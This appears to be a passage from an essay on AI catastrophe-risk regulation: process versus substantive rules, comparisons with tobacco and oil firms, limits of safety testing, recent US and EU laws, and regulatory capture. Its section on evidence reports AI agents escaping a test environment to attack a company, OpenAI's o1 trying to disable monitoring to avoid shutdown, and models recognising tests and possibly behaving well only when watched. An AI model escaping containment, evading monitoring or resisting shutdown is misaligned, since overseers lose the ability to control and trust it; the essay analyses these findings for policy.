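Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its AI systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how the company works, for example by requiring it to register a model, assess the risks and report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information.

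A reporting rule can be justified by a much smaller risk than a ban on training new models, largely because it costs less. Suppose a reporting rule costs the industry $50 million a year and would prevent 1% of disasters that each cause $10 trillion in damage. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of such a disaster is above 0.05%. A ban that cost $500 billion a year and prevented all such disasters would need a yearly chance above 5%. These figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any probability into the calculation. But someone who rejects every estimate for lack of data has more reason to want a reporting rule, because the reports would provide data.

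The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what role regulators should play in either. Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor had requested. That report counts forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and recommends that companies disclose more.

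Process rules can also correct an incentive that Wagner described for chemicals. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a claimant may obtain the document. If every developer must write a risk assessment, a company gains less by staying silent. The proposal by Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare one developer's records with its competitors', which no country they examined allowed in February 2025. Critics worry that the information might lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits, but that could happen only if it persuaded lawmakers or juries that there was a danger.

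### Is AI like tobacco?

When cigarette makers called the danger of smoking unproven, cigarettes were already killing people and researchers had measured the extra risk. Nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI catastrophe, so a person who doubts that such a catastrophe is likely is not denying anything scientists have observed.

Oil companies are a closer match to AI companies, because their scientists predicted harm before it occurred. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute that linked carbon dioxide to warmer oceans and melting ice caps. Exxon's own forecasts of warming proved fairly accurate, though the company publicly stressed their uncertainty. But those forecasts rested on well-understood physics and measurements of the atmosphere, whereas AI researchers have no equally reliable theory of how a more capable model will behave.

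The biggest difference from the cigarette companies of the 1950s is that some AI companies publicly warn of the danger themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published a long warning about what AI might do to humanity, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. After a disaster, a company that has published such warnings will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, although it could still say it had not expected that particular kind of disaster.

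A company can acknowledge a danger and still oppose a law meant to address it. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following year, OpenAI opposed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that the federal government should handle the issue. That could be a sincere view about which government should act.

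Amodei instead says that companies keep building systems they consider dangerous because commercial competition pushes them to cut corners. If he is right, exposing a secret memo would do less than it did with tobacco, because each company could admit the risk and still fear losing the market to a rival if it slowed down alone. A rule that applied to every company would address that problem.

AI companies most resemble tobacco companies in their control of information about their products. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but before then they usually need the company's permission. Microsoft never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that AI companies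 share the tobacco companies' motives. Regulators do not need to assume this either, because even an honest company may misjudge its product.

### Evidence before a disaster

A long run without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there was a 39% chance that the first nine would go well (0.9⁹).

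Smaller incidents can reveal a danger early. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents could escape a test environment and attack a real company, but not that they could defeat every attempt to stop them or would want to harm people. It is therefore better evidence for stricter controls on testing than for any estimate of the chance of extinction.

Tests can also show what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on a virology test, and newer models are more capable. A high score is hard to dismiss, because a model without the knowledge could not get one. But making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so the score is evidence about only one of several steps.

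Testing how a model will behave is harder. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o1 evidence that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. The situation was artificial, but the experiment showed that the behaviour was possible.

Good behaviour in tests has become less reassuring because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model might therefore behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

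Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, that a test catches 90% of dangerous models, and that safe models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If dangerous models often detect the test, and the test therefore catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. A failure still shows that the model is dangerous. Regulators should therefore give more weight to failures than to passes, unless a company can show that its model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

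A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company is responsible for the argument, and critics can challenge specific claims in it. Engineers can calculate how a pipe on an oil platform will fail, but an AI safety case may depend on tests that the model can recognise as tests. A regulator without its own experts may also approve a safety case simply because it is well written.

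### What the new laws require

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state could have acted before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. A judge would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable while experts disagreed about how large it was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

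A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which largely avoids that question. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. To win a penalty, the state must prove that a company broke one of these duties or made a misleading statement, but not that its model was dangerous. New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta was easier than a personal injury suit for a similar reason. But a company can write itself an undemanding framework, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

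New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and made the act similar to California's SB 53.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (those with large effects across the EU) from their most powerful models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is in this group, and a company that disagrees must show why its model does not belong there. The European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can also restrict or withdraw a model. As in *Pfizer*, regulators need solid grounds to act but do not have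 to wait for harm.

| Law | What the authority must show | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Lack of reasonable care over catastrophic risk, plus harm or an imminent threat | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53 | A broken duty to publish, report or follow the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | A broken duty to publish or report | $1 million, then $3 million |
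| EU AI Act | A failure to assess or reduce systemic risk, or to meet a related duty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Amodei wants the US government to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

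Deciding whether to block training would be the most difficult judgement for officials, because they would have to assess a model that did not exist yet. They could test its predecessor and forecast the improvement, but the forecast might be too high or too low. Legislators would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The government would rely heavily on the company's own data if it had to show that the training was dangerous. Requiring the company to show that the training was safe, as a drug maker must do for a medicine before selling it, might set a standard that no company could meet.

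### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei's critics suspect this because Anthropic would help write rules that it and other companies would have to follow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his latest proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

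The criticism comes from several political directions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called in September for everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

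A rule can be worth having even if it helps a company that supported it, as the regulation of tobacco shows. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" and argued that limits on advertising would protect the best-known brand. They had a point, but the law also gave the agency authority that campaigners had wanted for years.

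One way to test the charge is to ask who would bear the cost. Safety paperwork that costs $10 million takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. SB 53 deals with this by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks complained that a draft bill written by Anthropic would classify models by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and would eventually cover small startups. That objection is serious for a rule that could stop a startup from training a model, but less so for a duty to register one, where a badly drawn threshold would mean some extra paperwork.

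Companies might also capture regulators by supplying most of their information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on possible American AI rules. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it did not cover private meetings or lobbying, where companies might have more influence.

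Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would help a developer in court. Developers typically choose and pay their certifier under such schemes, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, since an insurer loses money when it trusts an unsafe company. But an insurer cannot lose more than the policy limit, so it too would bear only a small part of the cost of being wrong about a $10 trillion disaster.
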